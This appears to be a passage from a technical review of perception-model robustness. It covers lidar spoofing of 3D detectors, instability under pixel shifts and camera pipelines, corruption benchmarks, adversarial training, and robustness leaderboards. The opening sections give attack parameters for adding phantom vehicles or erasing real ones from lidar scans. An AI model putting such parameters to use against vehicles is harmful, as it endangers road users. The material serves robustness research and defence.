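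*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth in the number of points affected by spoofing, from Sun's 140 to 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. In the 2023 work, false detections on PointPillars and SECOND reached 51% to 98%. In 2025, Sato and colleagues showed that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking, and that removing the points in a 20° sector could erase a vehicle.

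### Opposite rankings in ATLAS

Most of this work tested early detectors that process one sweep at a time. *ATLAS* covers nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026, four of which combine several sweeps. Zhang, Panse and colleagues simulated the attacks on 195 Waymo drives of about 20 seconds each, alternating 32 normal sweeps with 32 attacked ones.

To add a vehicle, they placed 100 to 1,000 points recorded from a real one 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. They traced each laser beam to work out which real points the phantom vehicle would hide and which of its own points would be hidden. The phantom either kept a fixed distance from the car or stood still on the road. To remove a vehicle, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide. They also made the removal sometimes fail to start, based on earlier physical tests, and did not count those sweeps.

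An added vehicle counted as a success for the attacker if the detector drew a box that matched it closely, with an overlap of at least 70% of the two boxes' combined volume. A removal succeeded if no box matched the real vehicle that closely. The table shows the success rates for phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points standing on the road and for removal in a 60° sector:

| Detector | Sweeps used | Normal score | Phantom succeeds | Removal succeeds |
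|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, four sweeps | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, eight sweeps | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| MSF, four sweeps | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that resisted removal better were easier to fool with phantoms. Zhang, Panse and colleagues ranked the nine detectors on each attack across all settings, and a straight line through the two sets of ranks explained 87% of the variation. The number of sweeps a detector uses fits the table better than their distinction between strong and weak detectors. DSVT's normal score is close to that of the best detectors, but it uses one sweep and behaves like the other single-sweep models. CenterPoint with four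 sweeps has a lower normal score than CenterFormer but behaves like the other multi-sweep models.

The success criterion may also contribute. A more accurate detector draws tighter boxes, so it is more likely to meet the 70% threshold for matching a phantom and less likely to miss a real vehicle by the same standard.

The most effective removal of points, in a 20° sector, succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against every detector. The phantoms barely changed the ordinary benchmark score. MSF with eight sweeps reported more than half of them in the setting shown, but its average precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false vehicle has little effect on a score computed over all the objects in a drive. Filtering by confidence would not have removed all the phantoms, since for most detectors at least a fifth of those reported had a confidence above 0.7.

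CenterPoint with four sweeps evidently relies mostly on the newest sweep, so earlier normal sweeps gave limited protection against the removal of points in a 40° sector. The attack's success rate rose from zero to about 47% after one attacked sweep, although the other three were normal, and reached about 90% when all four were attacked. The next normal sweep reduced it to about 15%, even though three attacked sweeps were still among the four.

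### Pasted cars in the training data

Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute the success of phantoms partly to a common training method. To give a detector more examples per sweep, developers copy the points of labelled vehicles from one scene and paste them into another. The result is often a scan that a real lidar could not produce, for instance because a pasted vehicle appears behind a wall or fails to hide what lies behind it. The detector still learns to report these vehicles, and a phantom made of replayed points closely resembles them.

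The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers also hypothesised that a detector's memory of earlier sweeps lets errors build up, and they tried to separate the two explanations using a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking. The module predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied and filters out voxels in which it has little confidence before the detector looks for objects. They trained PHiM, a detector that processes each sweep sector by sector, with and without the module on a twentieth of the Waymo data.

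The module reduced the success rate of removal in a 60° sector from 87% to 82%, but made little difference at 20°, where almost every attack still succeeded. The success rate for phantoms rose in five of the six settings, by up to six percentage points. Since errors could not build up over several sweeps in this test, Zhang, Panse and colleagues take the result as support for the pasting explanation. But the module also raised PHiM's normal score from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real vehicles may report more phantoms for that reason alone. Training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would test the explanation more directly.

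## Ordinary variation with no attacker

The outputs of perception models also change without any tampering. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed a water bottle twice with the same phone, a second apart and without touching it. MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, labelled one picture "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

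Sensor noise is the likely cause when a label changes without an attacker, but it can only change the label of a picture already close to the border between two classes. In the linear classifier used earlier, random noise of one step per value typically moves the score by 0.015, which can change the label only if the score is within a few hundredths of zero. Other everyday differences are less random, and they change more labels.

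### Moving the picture by one pixel

A camera that turns very slightly records the same scene one pixel further to the side. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this changes the label. They tested six pretrained image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test they cropped a random square from each photograph, then shifted the crop by one pixel diagonally. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

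For five of the networks, the label changed on 5% to 14% of the cropped pictures and 11% to 29% of those with a black background. Azulay and Weiss did not search for a damaging shift.

This is surprising, because a convolution layer applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. If the picture moves by one pixel, the layer's output should move by one pixel too, and the sum of all the outputs should stay the same. But to save computation, most networks keep only every second output at several of their layers. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a row of seven values, which the table extends by one line:

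| | Original | Moved by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 1 0 0 (sum 1) |
| Signal after blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second blurred value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| The same, keeping only values above 5 | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

Without blurring, the signal survives or disappears depending on whether it falls on an even or an odd position. Engineers call this aliasing, and it happens whenever a system takes fewer than two samples per cycle of the finest pattern in a signal. Blurring before sampling removes the finest patterns and makes the two sums equal. Blurring does not fully solve the problem, because the next nonlinear unit can make the sums differ again, as the last row shows.

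Developers routinely train on randomly placed crops, but this only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set, where photographers have usually centred the subject. The label almost never changed for such pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Frames from a car's camera may well resemble the second group, because no photographer centres the subject in them.

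Newer models do better on a similar test. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved a 224-pixel crop inside a 256-pixel picture, so that one column of pixels left the view and a new one entered, as happens when a camera turns. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose label changed:

| Model | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
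| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| AFC, built to avoid aliasing | 1.0% | 2.7% |

OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion pictures but is no more stable than ResNet-50, so a huge training set is evidently not enough to make a model stable. These models' internal features are less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's features to find each picture's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class, and the worst one-pixel shift changed the match for 38% of pictures. This instability matters because developers often build detectors and depth models on such features.

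A model's average score can stay almost the same when many of its individual outputs change. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that DINOv2's score for labelling every pixel fell only from 0.762 to 0.760 when the picture was shifted with wrap-around. The score measures overlap with the correct labels over a whole test set, so many pixels' labels could have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

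### The same scene through five phones

Cidon and colleagues also tested what happens after the light has reached the sensor. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and took 68,125 photographs. One fixed copy of MobileNetV2 classified them all. They called a picture unstable if the model was right on at least one version of it and clearly wrong on at least one other. Further experiments varied one part of the process at a time:

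| What differed | Versions compared | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 5 | 14–17% |
| Image-processing software | 2 | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | 0.6% |

The rows do not add up to a total. A picture has more chances to count as unstable when more versions of it are compared, so the second row is the most striking because its result came from only two versions. Cidon and colleagues could not access the full image processing on phones, so they converted raw files with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins. Two real phones may differ by more or less than these programs do.

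Accuracy hardly reveals these changes in the model's answers. It was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% at the three JPEG qualities, although the answers disagreed on 7.6% of the pictures. Gains on some pictures cancelled losses on others. The model had low confidence on most of the unstable pictures, as one would expect near a decision boundary, but for a noticeable minority it was very confident on one phone and unsure on another.

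The variation in the last row of the table came mostly from JPEG decoding rather than from the phones' processors. In that test, a new set of five phones received identical files. Two gave different results from the other three, and Cidon and colleagues found that these two decoded the same JPEG file into different pixel values. With PNG files, which store pixel values exactly, all five phones agreed on every picture.

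### Software that differs between training and use

A JPEG decoder has to calculate many cosines, and some programs use a faster approximation. Programs also differ in how they shrink a picture to the size the network expects. Developers often train with one company's software and then run the finished model with another's. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the cost on more than 20 networks by training each in one fixed setting and changing the software only for the test. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy for the three classifiers and in points of average precision for the detector:

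| Mismatch | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | MCUNet, for tiny devices | Faster R-CNN, a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Resizing method, worst | 1.7 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Colour conversion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pooling at the picture's edge | 1.2 | – | – | 3.1 |
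| All mismatches together | 4.0 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 10.7 |

The pooling row concerns a single setting, which decides whether a layer may use a window that extends past the edge of the picture. The detector's total loss also includes 2.4 points that arise because some programs add 1 when they calculate the edges of a box and others don't. The detector starts at 37.4 points and loses 10.7, more than a quarter of its score, with the same weights and the same photographs.

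Rounding to 16 bits barely affected the classifiers' accuracy, which fits the agreement between phone processors. Rounding to 8 bits also seemed harmless for ResNet-50 when tested alone, but it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points when the other mismatches were already present. Testing each mismatch separately can therefore miss some of the accuracy loss.

All these figures are changes in accuracy. If gains and losses cancelled here as they did for JPEG quality, the share of pictures whose label changed was considerably larger than the change in accuracy.

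### Benchmarks for blur, fog and noise

Separate tests cover larger disturbances, such as fog or a dirty lens. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial effects to ImageNet's validation photographs. The effects fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each effect has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to almost destroying the picture.

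Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness are not equally hard, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate for effect $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Over the 15 effects, ResNet-50's error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. On unaltered pictures it made about half as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how much the effects raised each network's error rate. By that measure ResNet-50 was slightly worse than AlexNet, so its lower error rate on the altered pictures came from being more accurate in general.

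The ImageNet-C benchmark is distributed as lightly compressed JPEG files, and this format affects the results. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested an Inception v3 model trained on noisy images. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the model classified 57% of images correctly when the noise was added in memory, but 10% when the images came from the published files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

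For three-dimensional detectors, Dong and colleagues (2023) defined 27 effects on lidar and camera data, including weather, sensor noise and missing laser beams. They applied these to three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. *RoboFusion* (2024) points out that only the validation data contain the effects, so a detector trained in the usual way is not exposed to them before the test. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a similar set for systems that combine lidar and cameras, again with several severity levels.

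These remain standard tests. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares detectors on all 27 effects. It scores only cars on KITTI-C but all ten object classes on nuScenes-C, so a detector's two scores cannot be compared. Artificial fog may differ from real fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) therefore uses KITTI-C's rain, fog and strong sunlight alongside DENSE, a dataset that includes recordings of real fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres.

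### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

A model's error rate under random noise can be used to estimate its error rate under deliberate attack, and vice versa. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise", which also contains the bound on noisy copies of an image described earlier.

Suppose the border between right and wrong answers is flat near a picture, at L2 distance $d$. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border matters, and that part is a single bell-curve number, also with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model errs when this number exceeds $d$. If that happens with probability $\mu$, then

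$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $\mu$ = 1% it is −2.33.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 steps, is added to each value and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. Spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 0.23 is about one step per value. A model that classifies 99% of very grainy pictures correctly can therefore still fail when each value changes by about one step in the right direction.

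The formula also helps interpret the water bottle example. If noise of one step per value changes a picture's label in one frame out of a hundred, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of only 2.3 steps, so an attacker would need almost no perturbation.

Real networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest misclassified input. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line.

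The link breaks in several places:

- A CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training had its errors further away than the formula predicts.
- For handwritten digits, adversarial training increased resistance to small perturbations without improving accuracy in noise at all.
- Fog and low contrast follow no such rule. On the strongest contrast effect, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary one.

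The link between errors in noise and adversarial errors still provides a quick check on a defence. If a defence has moved the errors further from the original inputs, accuracy in Gaussian noise should normally improve too. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked the gradient, and none improved accuracy in this noise.

### Flicker in video

Small input changes between video frames can make a detector's boxes flicker. Suppose the software shows boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50, and a parked car scores 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 in three successive frames. The box disappears in the middle frame and then returns, although the confidence fell by only 0.03. Software that tracks objects over several frames can keep track of the car through the missed frame.

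Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, that comes close to measuring this for classifiers. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding, tilting or brightening it a little at a time. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames with different labels:

$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big)$$

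On sequences that gradually change a picture's size, ResNet-18's flip probability was 15.6%. If a 30-frame-per-second camera produced equally large changes between frames, the label would change four to five times a second. These sequences mostly leave out the new noise and compression in each frame of real video, and ResNet-18 is an old network.

Flicker is partly separate from accuracy in bad conditions. Adding batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, made one classifier more accurate on ImageNet-C but made its predictions flicker more on ImageNet-P. A developer who tests only with fog and blur can therefore miss flicker.

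### Remedies, and whether they stop an attacker

Anti-aliasing works well against shifts if the designer applies it throughout the network. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks that only blurred before subsampling, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels on shrunken pictures. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) also removed the aliasing that nonlinear units cause in a vision transformer, and used a form of attention that responds equally to whole-pixel and fractional shifts. The share of labels that stayed the same after a random wrap-around shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%. Accuracy on unshifted pictures barely changed, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

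Their network also resists an attacker who can only shift the picture. Under the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction, its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 70.9% for the ordinary version. However, the design does not limit how strongly the network responds to a pattern of one-step changes. Blurring weakens the finest patterns, but an attacker can choose coarser ones.

Shifman and Weiss found a method that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. When the camera moves by a pixel, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network gets exactly the same input. With DINOv2, the method reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. An attacker who can alter pixel values could still attack the selected crop, or try to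 make another one score higher.

Training on varied pictures, known as augmentation, makes a model's output differ less between phones. After Cidon and colleagues retrained MobileNetV2 on Samsung photographs, 7.2% of pictures were unstable between the Samsung and an iPhone. Adding randomly distorted copies, with a penalty whenever the network's output differed between a photograph and its copy, lowered the share to 4.5%. Using matching iPhone photographs as the copies lowered it to 3.9%.

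Augmentation helps less reliably outside the conditions it imitates. Training with noise raised Inception v3's average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% across the effects that Ford and colleagues could test in memory, but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60% to 54%. The same training gave moderate protection against small worst-case perturbations, though less than adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pasting extra vehicles into lidar training scenes may make models more likely to mistake phantom vehicles for real ones.

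A defence's success against ordinary changes is poor evidence that it will stop an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it cut the flip probability on small pictures by 41%. Defences against attack can also make models more sensitive to ordinary changes. In the SysNoise tests, adversarial training increased the accuracy loss for four of the five kinds of mismatch.

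Software mismatches are the easiest variation to fix. Developers can use the same decoder, resizing method and settings in training and on the device or, where that is impossible, pick the software at random for each training step. In the SysNoise tests, a ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%, depending on the method used on the device. Training with randomly mixed methods narrowed the range to between 75.8% and 76.4%. There is no reason to expect either approach to protect against an attacker. Exact matching may even help an attacker, because a perturbation computed on a private copy of the system will then behave the same way on the real device.

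## Training networks to be less sensitive

Using matching software and anti-aliasing makes a network less sensitive to everyday variation, while adversarial training is meant to make it less sensitive to deliberate changes. In adversarial training, each training image is altered to mislead the network, which then learns the correct label for the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with one-step attacks, and the version that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, which uses projected gradient descent, became the standard method.

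### A minimum over a maximum

Madry and colleagues wrote the goal as two nested searches:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, averaged over all images $x$ with their labels $y$. One training iteration on a batch of images runs like this:

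1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on the images. For a budget of 8/255, a common choice is ten attack steps of 2/255 each.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, and throw the altered images away.

Each iteration needs new attacks because the previous one changed the weights. The weight update treats each perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this under mild conditions if the attack has found the perturbation that maximises the loss. In practice, the attack finds only an approximate maximum.

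For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution. With labels of +1 and −1, the worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct label to

$$y\,(w\cdot x)-\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

so a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the score than the attacker can take away. In the earlier example of dog photographs with a faint texture, the texture adds 0.5 to the score, but an attacker with a one-step budget can subtract 1. Training against that attacker therefore pushes the weights on the texture to zero. With a budget of a quarter of a step, the texture would still be worth 0.25, and the weights would survive.

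The attacks greatly increase the compute needed for training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one. A rough count gives a similar figure. An attack step needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights, so it takes about two thirds of the arithmetic of an ordinary iteration, and ten steps take as much as 6.7 iterations. Learning from both the original and the altered image adds two more, for a total of 8.7.

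### When cheap attacks teach the wrong lesson

A single attack step would remove most of that cost. It works well at small budgets and then fails abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives these results for CIFAR-10 networks, tested with AutoAttack at the same budget as in training:

| Budget, in pixel steps | One-step training, clean and robust accuracy | One-step training with stronger random noise |
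|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8%, 74.7% | 89.3%, 73.1% |
| 4 | 87.9%, 61.6% | 86.3%, 59.8% |
| 16 | 74.6%, 0% | 52.9%, 22.5% |

The network in the bottom left cell performs well on ordinary images but gets every attacked one wrong, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The two-pixel model used earlier to explain projected gradient descent shows how this can happen. Its score was the same before and after one full-size attack step but dipped in between. A network trained only on full-size steps can learn such dips around many images, and a developer who tests it with the same one-step attack will not detect them. Stronger random noise before the attack step prevented the collapse here. More attack steps also prevent it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ten-step training gave a smaller network 47.0% robust accuracy at 8 steps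 and 22.3% at 16.

The top row is most relevant to changes near the limit of what an image file can record. At a budget of two steps, even training that takes little compute lets a network classify about three quarters of the images correctly under attack, compared with 4% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues attacked at the same budget.

Training for too long causes a different problem, usually called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images peaked right after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight change), then fell significantly as training continued. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the network apparently memorises how to resist attacks on those particular images. A developer can stop training at the peak or use more images.

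### TRADES

Plain adversarial training learns only from altered images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates being right from being steady:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an attack changes the class probabilities, and is zero if they don't change. It ignores the label, so only the first term penalises a network that gives the same wrong output with and without the attack.

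The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalises changes in a network's output under attack. In an invented example, two networks each choose between two classes. An attack lowers the probability that network A gives the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, and lowers network B's from 0.8 to 0.7. With $\beta=5$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the loss is 1.24 for A and 0.35 for B. With $\beta=0.5$, A has the lower loss, at 0.22 against 0.24.

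On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for Madry and colleagues' network of the same design. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.1%. The new loss may not account for all of the nine-point difference in robust accuracy, because a 2020 entry trained with the plain method, but stopped before robust overfitting set in, reached 53.4%, although with a larger network.

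### Millions of generated pictures

More training images helped more than a new loss did, and most of them came from image generators. The leaderboard has five entries that use one network design, WideResNet-70-16, with different training images:

| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Plus additional real photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
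| Plus 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Plus 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Plus 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other details of training changed too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the images. Still, the last two rows suggest that image quality matters more than quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (0 is perfect), and found that lower FID gave more robust networks. They trained their best model on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another model, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy on real test photographs.

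Their best model tops the CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* lists a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% and 93.6%, because it uses only the AutoAttack score. That model adds MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average. Like rounding, this hides the gradient, and an attack that worked around it cut the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

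The ranking has no entry later than 2024. The ordinary network at the bottom has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more of the same would go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

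where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found from the runs. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ does not, so it sets a floor for the loss and a ceiling for robust accuracy.

The formula implied that network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

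Long-range forecasts suggest that even with unlimited perfect data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ operations for the record model. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate across a roughly billionfold increase in computation, and they assume today's network designs and training methods. Even so, the forecast makes it implausible that scale alone will solve the problem.

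The ceiling may exist because the attack makes some images hard for people to recognise too. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. They were right about 64% of the time on average, and their accuracy was roughly 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy under attack would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

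Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Their stricter count found 727 invalid images, or 7% of the test set. It treated an image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four judges (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. For 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, the attack had redrawn a horse as something else. The network scores 79.5% when the invalid images are excluded.

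The study was small, and the judges knew the project. The match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling could also be chance, since a network's limit need not equal that of three people. But the invalid images are hard to dismiss. They show that changing each value in a 32 × 32 pixel photograph by up to eight steps is enough to make a new object appear, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Changes of one or two steps are far less able to do this.

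### Newer attempts

The highest score since then comes from a network without adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes a network of units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours. The units start in random states, so the tests used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Robust accuracy was 76.6% and clean accuracy was 86.8%.

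Images that the researchers had altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.6%, which is below the current record. This transferred attack also lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which is a sign of masked gradients, and the researchers say that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

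Wang replaced the final weighted sums in existing adversarially trained networks with a comparison of distances and retrained only that part. Wang reports that this improved several leading models. The new part contains an abrupt choice that hides the gradient, so Wang also attacked substitute models, including the original network.

High robust accuracy under one norm is little evidence of robustness under another. XCiT-S12, an adversarially trained vision transformer, has 56% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the leaderboard. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), attacks could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels to any colour, and the transformer's robust accuracy fell below 10%. A network trained against such sparse changes had a robust accuracy of about one third.

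### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks. *VanillaBench* instead compares 186 of them, all from RobustBench, with networks trained in the normal way:

| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost against the best ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
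|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. No robust model matched the best ordinary one on any test. The ten most robust models in each group did better than average, but still trailed the best ordinary model by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

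The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself. The ImageNet record of 91.0%, for example, belongs to CoCa, a very large model trained on billions of other images. The last column gives a fairer but rougher comparison, because about half of the models had no published figure for an ordinary network of the same design, so *VanillaBench* uses a related network. Restricting the comparison to exact matches gives losses of 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Some of the ordinary ImageNet networks were also trained with older methods, which would make the loss look too small.

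### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent, and proved it for a simple kind of data. If the visible shapes alone identify 95% of the pictures, a classifier that has to withstand one-step changes stays at 95%, while one that also uses the faint dog texture is almost never wrong on unaltered pictures. More training data would not help, because the texture does predict the label.

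Real networks often behave this way. In the one-step training results above, raising the budget from 2 to 16 steps lowered clean accuracy by 36 points in the network that did not collapse. The oscillator network is a starker example. When its units had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 87% to 92% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

Pang and colleagues (2022) argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes partly from how robust accuracy is defined. Under that definition, a network must give the same answer for every change within the budget, even when the altered picture shows something else. If a picture of a horse is changed so much that people no longer see a horse, a network that agrees with them is counted as wrong.

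The leaderboard is better evidence that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. The current leader's robust accuracy is 30 points higher than that of Madry and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Combining two networks can also help. MixedNUTS (2024) mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one, and gives the robust network more weight when that network's confidence is high. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, it has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, while the most robust single network has 75.2% and 42.7%. Part of the eight-point gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the ordinary network's additional training images.

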